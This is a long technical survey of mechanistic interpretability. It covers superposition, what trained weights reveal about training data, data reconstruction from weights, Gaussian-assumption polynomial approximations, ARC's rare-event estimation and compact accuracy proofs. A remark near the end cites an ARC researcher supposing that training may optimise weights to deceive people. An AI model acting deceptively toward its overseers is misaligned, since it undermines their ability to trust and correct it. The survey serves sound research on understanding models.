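| Method | What it can show | What it needs besides the weights | How it deals with superposition |
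|---|---|---|---|
| Feature channel codes | Which inputs a small network combines | Labelled inputs and the general form of the formula | Reads shared neurons, mostly where each function could have had its own |
| ROTATE | Which concepts a neuron responds to or promotes | A vocabulary, plus text for descriptions and tests | Separates concepts mixed in one neuron, if they have characteristic tokens |
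| Token scores for autoencoder features | Which tokens a feature recognizes or promotes | An autoencoder trained on activations | Leaves it to the autoencoder |
| Singular vectors of CLIP | What an attention head can write | A pool of phrases and a text network | Cannot separate more features than dimensions |
| Bilinear layers | Exactly how inputs interact | A model built with such layers | Makes interference explicit but does not identify it |
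| Weight-sparse training | Which small circuit can do a task | A specially trained model, task examples and average activations | Mostly avoids it |
| Rules for single weights | When a weight matters | A large collection of text | Works mainly in models trained to avoid it |

ROTATE is the best evidence here that an analyst can separate overlapping concepts in an existing language model without running it. The codes found by Adler and colleagues are closer to a complete explanation because they give the formula the network computes, but they do this only for small networks whose inputs already have labels.

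## What weights record about the training data

A vocabulary or a pool of phrases can supply names for features, but not how often the features occur together. One reply to the argument from superposition is that training leaves traces of those statistics in the weights. An analyst can use these traces only if different statistics produce different weights and the statistics can be inferred from the weights. The first condition often holds, but inferring the statistics is much less reliable.

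### How co-occurrence shapes the arrangement

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with two dimensions on two kinds of related features. Correlated features were always active on the same inputs, but their strengths were unrelated. Features for fur, ears and eyes might behave this way in pictures of animals. In a set of anticorrelated features, only one could be active at a time.

When the network had enough room, it gave correlated features directions at right angles. With less room, it placed their directions close together, so that each feature raised the other's reading instead of lowering it. With less room still, it kept only one direction for two correlated features a and b, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to get opposing directions, as in the two-feature network.

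In 2025, Olah and colleagues tried a larger version with two sets of 100 features. Each input had two active features, both from the same set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values.

The difference in the data behind this result is small. If the two sets are active equally often, any two features from the same set are active together on one input in 9,900. If all 200 features were independent and equally frequent, any two would be active together on one input in 10,000. Pairs within a set were therefore active together about as often as they would be by chance, while pairs from different sets were never active together. Across thousands of such pairs, this was enough to change the distribution of the weights, though the result is very preliminary.

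Weights trained on real text also reflect which words occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August" in these passages. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and the directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with those for the months they occur with.

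The network barely reconstructed the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better when related words, such as the band members' surnames, were also present. In 81% of the held-out passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. An analyst could learn from the weights alone that the network reconstructs the word poorly in isolation and which other words help, but not how rarely the word occurs in isolation.

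### What the arrangement leaves open

The two-feature network shows that an arrangement can reveal little about the training data. Let p again be the probability that a given feature is active, and q the probability that both are. With weights of 1 and −1, sharing the dimension gives a lower error than storing one feature whenever q is less than p. If an analyst finds the shared arrangement and assumes that training produced the better of these two options, they can infer that q is less than p. But q can never be greater than p, so this rules out only features that always occur together. If training could also have given both features the same direction, the upper limit on q falls to 4p/7. That still allows any p, and any q from zero to more than half of p.

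The exact size of the weights could reveal more. Suppose that training can scale the weights to w and −w, and that there are no biases. If the strengths of active features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected error is lowest at

w² = (8p − 5q) / (8p − 6q).

This is 1 if the two features are never active together, about 1.04 if q is a quarter of p, and 1.1 if q is half of p. An analyst could therefore calculate the ratio q/p from w, but not p or q. Features active on half of all inputs lead to the same w as features active on one input in a million, provided the ratio is the same. The calculation also requires knowing how strong active features are. If their strength is always 1, they cancel whenever both are active, whatever w is. The best w is then 1 for every ratio below 1, so the ratio can't be calculated from the weights.

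Biases can record a feature's frequency, p, more directly. If the network leaves a feature out, the best bias for it is the feature's average value, which is p/2 when strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An analyst who knows the distribution of strengths can therefore calculate p from the bias, though this reasoning covers only features that the network leaves out.

Without a ReLU, the best network keeps the combinations of features that vary most in the data, called the principal components, and discards the rest. If two features are equally variable and positively correlated, a network with one hidden dimension keeps the direction (1, 1)/√2, whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.9. The weights record which combination varies most but not by how much, so many datasets lead to the same weights.

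Traces of correlation also disappear as networks get wider. In a synthetic experiment by Prieto and colleagues, twelve features had correlations that formed a ring. Networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the ring, those with six to ten arranged the features in opposite pairs, and a network with twelve placed them all at right angles, although the correlations in the data were the same each time. In the networks trained on text, the months lost their order at a smaller width than the Roman numerals did. Groups of related words faded as the width increased from 200 to 800, then reappeared when training included weight decay. An analyst who finds no structure in the weights therefore can't conclude that the features are unrelated.

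Structure can also appear without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of American cities to predict the compass direction between them. Each pair occurred only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others, but the network's representations of the cities still contained a map of the United States because the task requires coordinates. To distinguish such cases from the circle of months, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches the features' actual co-occurrence. That check requires the same statistics the analyst hoped to infer from the weights. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that one has to interpret an observed arrangement together with the training objective and the distribution of the features.

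Chance also affects which classes have similar directions and which have opposing ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks trained on the same kind of data from different random starting points. The score measures how closely these patterns match between each pair of networks, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives averages over ten networks for each kind of data.

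| Correlations in the inputs | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The arrangement of features is good evidence about correlations that run through the whole dataset, because those correlations largely determine it. If only pairs of classes are correlated, most of the arrangement varies from one training run to the next, so an analyst with a single network could easily mistake an accident of training for a property of the data.

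### Recovering the training examples

If researchers could recover the training examples from the weights, they could count co-occurrences directly instead of interpreting angles. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that such recovery is sometimes possible for small image classifiers.

Their method relies on a theorem about ReLU networks that learn to separate two classes. If training continues long enough under certain conditions, the weights θ approach a solution, up to overall scale, of

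θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + λ₃y₃g₃ + …

Each term in the sum corresponds to one training example. The example's label yᵢ is 1 or −1, gᵢ is the gradient (how the network's output on that example changes with each weight), and λᵢ is zero or positive. Haim and colleagues start from random images and adjust them, along with the λs, until the sum comes as close as possible to the actual weights.

"Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks" reports recovering a significant fraction of the training images from the weights of classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Each classifier was trained on 500 images for a million passes, until the loss was below 10⁻⁶. For the colour images, such a network has about 4.1 million weights, and the 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Each weight gives one equation and each pixel value is an unknown, so there are more equations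 than unknowns.

Language models, by contrast, train on far more text than their weights can store. The one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied trained on about 34 tokens per parameter. Even at 32 bits per parameter, its weights have less than one bit of storage per token. They could still contain many of the text's statistics.

The method also recovers only examples on the margin, those the network classifies least confidently, because λ is zero for all others. These examples are not a random sample, so an analyst who counted features in them could misjudge how often each feature occurs in the training data, even if every recovered image were perfect.

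Later work relaxed some conditions and added others. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, to weight decay and to other loss functions. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports recovering images that look the same as the originals from a two-layer network trained on 100 colour images. The network's last layer had four weights for every pixel value in the training set, which works out at more than 120,000 neurons. The reconstruction also requires the last layer's weights from before training.

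*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that a related method works for networks of finite width, whereas an earlier proof assumed infinite width. The method searches for examples whose gradients add up to the change in the weights during training. If a two-layer network is wide enough and its first layer stays at its random starting values, every training example very probably has a reconstruction closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training examples.

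The proof assumes that all inputs have the same length, that each example has a noticeable influence on the weights, and that the search finds an exact optimum. It also requires a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU. If the data occupy only a few dimensions, a narrower network is enough. In experiments where they trained every layer, Tansley and colleagues estimated those dimensions from the change in the first layer's weights.

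### Different training sets that fit the same weights

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the equation Haim and colleagues used can have infinitely many solutions. A ReLU network applies the same linear rule to all inputs that activate the same neurons. If two training examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, a single example between them can therefore replace both without changing the equation's sum. Splitting one example into two can also preserve the sum. In a two-layer network whose training examples don't span the whole input space, splitting can produce solutions arbitrarily far from the real data.

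Merging examples can make features that never occur together seem to always occur together. Suppose one example contains only feature 1, (1, 0), and another contains only feature 2, (0, 1), and both have the same label, activate the same neurons and have equal λs. A single example (½, ½), which contains both features, fits the weights just as well with twice that λ. Even an exact solution of the equation therefore may not determine whether two features co-occur. This ambiguity is limited to inputs that activate the same neurons, so a network that handles the features with different neurons may preserve more information about their co-occurrence.

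Knowing something about the data in advance makes reconstruction easier. Haim and colleagues started their search at a suitable scale for images and penalized impossible pixel values. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started searches at various distances. All the searches satisfied the equation almost equally well, but the reconstructions got worse the further the starting distance was from the true one. Reconstruction of colour images also failed when they shifted all the training pixels by a large constant that the search did not account for. For ordinary images, however, anyone can guess the range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could infer this kind of information from the network itself.

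An analyst who wants only the training data's statistics doesn't need the original examples. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) sets the more modest goal of finding weighted artificial examples whose distribution resembles that of the training data. Pictures of cats and dogs reconstructed from a classifier's weights would show what kind of data to expect, even if those pictures were not in the training set.

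In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) pursued a similar goal for language models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched a large collection of public text for passages that would move the original weights in the same direction. To test the selected passages, they trained the original model on them.

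| Task and measure | Random passages | Selected passages | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Predicting web text with a 3-billion-parameter model (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The selected passages were much more useful than random ones, so the weights contain information about the fine-tuning data. But the selected passages were hardly more similar to that data. In the web-text experiment, a measure of distance from the fine-tuning data was 1.329 for selected passages and 1.331 for random ones. Text can have much the same effect on a model as the real training data without having similar content, so an analyst who assumed that both had the same co-occurrence statistics could be wrong.

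Even a perfect copy of the training data would not show which inputs a network receives in use. In the Harry Potter example, the user could have learned from training statistics that the combination was unfamiliar, but not that it would occur on every page.

### When an explanation describes the data

The limits of what weights record are a reason to use data, but explanations built on data can describe the data instead of the network. Suppose Chughtai and Bushnaq's network, which ignores the curve on which its inputs x and y lie, adds x and y, and that y always equals x² in the data. An analyst who studied only those inputs could describe the output as x + x² and conclude that the network squares x. That description would be correct on every input in the dataset, but if x is 2 and y is 3, it predicts 6, while the network outputs 5.

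The mistake is obvious from the weights, since the network only adds its inputs. The weights contain no trace of the curve, because the network doesn't use it. Someone with only the weights would describe the mechanism correctly but could not discover that x and y are related.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found evidence of a similar problem in the methods researchers use on language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random weights, which had learned nothing from text.

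A language model then described each autoencoder feature from examples of text that activated it. To score a description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The test could still detect a lack of structure, because scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred, leaving the same word with no consistent representation.

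A possible explanation is that language is sparse, and that a random network preserves enough of this sparsity for an autoencoder to find it. A feature that responds to one word can then get a good description and a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. This resembles the earlier finding that a probe can read logical ANDs from a layer of random neurons.

Despite this result, autoencoders can still detect some effects of training. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found a clear difference. In networks that process chess games, autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure after training. Heap and colleagues found a difference in the large language models as well when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in later layers of the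 trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

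## Explanations that assume an input distribution

An analyst can state an assumption about the inputs and derive what the weights do under it. This is an option when the analyst can't infer the input statistics from the weights and doesn't want an explanation fitted to one dataset. The assumption may be a probability distribution, such as "all inputs are equally likely", or a set of inputs, such as those with few active features in the guarantee for logical ANDs. The result describes the network in use only if the assumption fits the inputs the network receives.

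### Turning a layer into a polynomial

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. They wanted to find features of the model itself, and it is unclear how far sparse autoencoders learn features of the data instead. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariances, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

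Their method replaces a layer of neurons, f, with the polynomial that is closest to it on average. For a linear polynomial βᵀx + α, the best coefficients are

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[f(x), x] and α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x].

One would normally estimate these averages by running the layer on data. The Gaussian assumption makes that unnecessary. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, so the number z that a neuron computes before its ReLU has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that follow from the weights and the assumed distribution. The neuron's average output is then

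E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Similar formulas give the covariances. If the polynomial also includes products of two inputs, an analyst can study its coefficients by eigendecomposition, as with a bilinear layer.

Belrose and Rigg tested this on a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. A quadratic polynomial explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Calculating the polynomial exactly for the mixture would have required too much computation because the covariance matrix of its terms has about 95 billion entries, so they started from the formula for a single standard Gaussian and adjusted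 the coefficients on samples from the mixture.

The linear polynomial also made correct predictions about real images. Belrose and Rigg found the ten directions in the 784-dimensional input space that the polynomial depends on. Removing four of them from the test images brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still recognise the digits.

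MNIST is a favourable case because people find it hard to tell samples from such a mixture apart from real digits. Where a Gaussian is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting with the polynomial from their formula and fine-tuning it on samples from the distribution of interest, so the method then requires data. They also consider quadratic the highest degree that is feasible to compute for layers with tens of thousands of dimensions.

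### A Gaussian that leaves out sparsity

The first output of the two-feature network, ReLU(z) with z = x₁ − x₂, shows how a Gaussian assumption can go wrong. Suppose each feature is active independently on 2% of inputs, with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then z has mean 0 and variance 0.0131, so σ is about 0.115. The Gaussian formula gives an average output of 0.115 × 0.399, or about 0.046.

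The true average is easy to calculate, because the output is above zero in only two cases:

- Only feature 1 is active, with probability 0.0196. The average output is then 1/2, which contributes 0.0098.
- Both features are active, with probability 0.0004. The average output is then 1/6, which contributes about 0.0001.

The total is about 0.0099, so the Gaussian estimate is more than four times too high, even though its mean and variance are correct. The real z is zero on 96% of inputs and occasionally large, whereas a Gaussian z is almost never exactly zero and is positive half the time. The Gaussian assumption in effect makes both features active on every input, which removes the sparsity that superposition depends on.

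The same error affects the polynomials. The best linear polynomial has the correct slope of ½ under either distribution, but its constant is wrong under the Gaussian assumption. The quadratic is further off, since the Gaussian assumption gives 0.023 + 0.5z + 1.74z², while the best quadratic for the sparse inputs is 0.002 + 0.5z + 0.62z².

| z | True output | Quadratic from the Gaussian assumption | Best quadratic for the sparse inputs |
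|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (only feature 2, at full strength) | 0 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 0 (neither feature) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (only feature 1, at half strength) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 1 (only feature 1, at full strength) | 1 | 2.26 | 1.12 |

An analyst who treated the Gaussian quadratic as an explanation would conclude that the neuron responds strongly to feature 2, but feature 2 never activates the neuron.

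A mixture of Gaussians removes most of the error. It has one Gaussian for each combination of active features (none, only the first, only the second, both), each with the correct probability, mean and variance, and it gives an estimated average of about 0.0101. But those probabilities are the co-occurrence statistics, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations.

A single Gaussian is much more accurate for a neuron that combines many features. If a neuron adds 500 features of this kind and subtracts another 500, about 20 of the 1,000 are active at a time, and the Gaussian estimate of the neuron's average output is less than 1% too high. The assumption therefore works for neurons that receive many active features at once but fails for those that receive few, and a network in superposition makes the fewest errors in the latter case.

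### Estimating a network's average output

The same problem arises in a deeper network, where each layer changes the shape of the distribution that the next layer receives. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed a way to track these changes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) assumes standard Gaussian inputs and estimates the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it.

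The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. At each weight matrix, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants directly from the old ones. At each nonlinear step, it approximates the activation function by a series of polynomials and keeps only cumulants up to a chosen order K. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

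For networks of n neurons per layer with random weights and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² for an error of about ε. Sampling, which runs random inputs through the network, takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, comparing errors for equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. ARC's companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes that the algorithms often have longer running times than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

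The advantage is larger for rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually not include such an event.

The proof and the experiments both concern untrained networks. According to ARC's post, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can matter much more in a trained network, and the algorithm would need extra "advice" about which of them to track. Sparse features create such departures. In the two-feature example, the third cumulant of z is zero because z is distributed symmetrically around zero. The fourth is so large that the simplest correction for it changes the estimate from 0.046 to −0.035, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative. Wu and colleagues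 similarly found that tracking more cumulants can make estimates worse in narrow networks.

ARC works on this to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for an example. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of that structure. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals had outperformed naive sampling before the team turned to simpler, random networks.

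*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much the probability of a rare output can depend on whether its conditions occur together. In the example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability one in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Whether the conditions are independent depends on both the model and its inputs, so an analyst can't establish this from the weights alone.

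These estimates also wouldn't explain a network in the usual sense, because people wouldn't learn from them how it works. ARC expects that the explanation of the network's structure may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take this explanation as input and estimate how often something happens.

### Proving that a model is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a human-understandable explanation of a small transformer to prove how accurate it is. The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They assume that all 64⁴ sequences (nearly 17 million) are equally likely. They don't need a dataset, because the task itself defines the correct answers.

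The model has one attention head and no layers of neurons. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They trained 151 such models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and used this explanation to write proofs of the models' accuracy, of different lengths. The table shows how many arithmetic operations each kind of proof requires and the average accuracy it guarantees.

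| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group smaller numbers and assume the worst within each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simple approximations | about 2 million | 28.3% |

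The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on all the simplified sequences made from a given sequence's numbers, it is also right on that sequence. The third uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The shorter proofs generally gave better guarantees for models that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation that rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

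Small errors were the main obstacle. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and this product is almost entirely a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. Interference poses the same difficulty, since an analyst who treats it as noise still has to bound its total effect. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases, which ARC's algorithms provide.

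The guarantee also depends on the uniform distribution. The copying part of the model is less reliable for numbers below about 7. Under a uniform distribution, only about one sequence in 7,000 is made up entirely of such numbers, so these sequences hardly affect the average. But the guaranteed 95.3% wouldn't apply if someone used the model only to compare small numbers. Gross and colleagues say their method extends easily to other distributions, but the analyst has to specify which one.

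### Explanations for all inputs

An approximate description of a network often needs an assumption about the inputs, because its error can't be limited on every possible input. In a ReLU network without biases, such as the two-feature network, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. The description "the outputs equal the inputs" has the same property. If the network and the description differ by some amount on one input, they differ by t times that amount on the scaled input, so no finite limit on the error holds everywhere. Restricting feature strengths to between 0 and 1 is enough to limit the error.

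Language models receive tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there is always some finite limit for texts of limited length. But finding it by checking every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because four was the longest length at which they could feasibly check every case.

Cryptography suggests a further limit. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. The argument depends on an unproven belief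 and concerns deliberately scrambled weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces weights nobody can explain.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to obtain guarantees for real language models by restricting the inputs. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders as readable substitutes for parts of a model. They first tested how stable the substitutes' features are when a sentence is reworded. Replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the 20 most active features. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared features out of 20. When a language model paraphrased the sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features.

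They then used formal verification, software that proves limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs. For each layer, they built a region that contains the activations from reworded versions of a sentence and everything between them. The software then proved a limit, δ, on how far the substitute's output could be from the original layer's output anywhere in this region. In layer 1 of GPT-2, δ was typically below 1 for the autoencoder. Rewording alone can change the model's activations by as much, which makes this result less impressive. δ was larger in later layers. Searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so overly cautious proofs were not the only cause.

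Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay among the top 20 under rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of the cases with a single synonym.

Restricting the inputs makes a proof possible, but only a narrow one. The software can't yet handle a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region for each layer from recorded activations. Their results limit the error in particular regions and don't prove that an explanation valid on all inputs is impossible. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using methods from statistical physics to bound the effect of the fine details that an explanation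 leaves out. This would address the problem of accumulating small errors, but the paper is a research agenda and hasn't yet proved such a bound.

### What an analyst has to measure

Whether such an explanation is data-free depends on where its assumption comes from. Gross and colleagues chose the uniform distribution in advance, and Wu and colleagues chose the standard Gaussian, so their derivations use no data. Belrose and Rigg used the means and covariances of the inputs for MNIST, and Ladner and Althoff ran the model to find their regions, so those explanations are not data-free, even though much of the work is analysing weights.

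Applying any of these explanations to a network in use requires measuring its inputs. The ARC researcher agrees, and says for example that no analysis of a model can determine how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. He proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the model through its weights. His reason is that training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised the inputs in that way. He says ARC has spent very little time on this problem so far.

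If the assumed form of the distribution is right, dividing the work like this can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z is Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 0. Averaging the neuron's outputs over T samples gives an expected squared error of about 0.34/T. Using the samples only to estimate the mean of z, and then calculating the average output with the formula for a ReLU of a Gaussian input, reduces this error to about 0.25/T.

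More samples don't help if the assumed distribution has the wrong form. When an analyst fits a Gaussian to the sparse inputs of the two-feature network, the estimated average approaches 0.046 as the sample grows, but the true average is 0.0099. The analyst therefore has to check the properties of the distribution that the answer depends on, which here are how often z is positive and how large it is when positive. The mean and variance of z don't determine either one.

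An assumption about a set of inputs requires less. If the error is at most ε inside the set and at most B outside it, and a fraction η of inputs lie outside, the average error is at most

(1 − η)ε + ηB.

In the two-feature network, the summed squared error is at most 0.02 when the weaker feature has a strength of 0.1 or less, and at most 2 otherwise. If 1% of inputs violate this condition, the average error is at most about 0.04, however the inputs are otherwise distributed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs violate it, an analyst needs about 300 random inputs from actual use with no violations. The same test for a rate below one in a million needs about three million inputs.

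In a language model, the analyst would have to find the features first, as with the guarantee for logical ANDs. The sample also has to represent future use, which it won't if the users change or an attacker picks the inputs. Checking each input as it arrives avoids this problem, but it works only for conditions on individual inputs, since no single input can show that a distribution is Gaussian or uniform.
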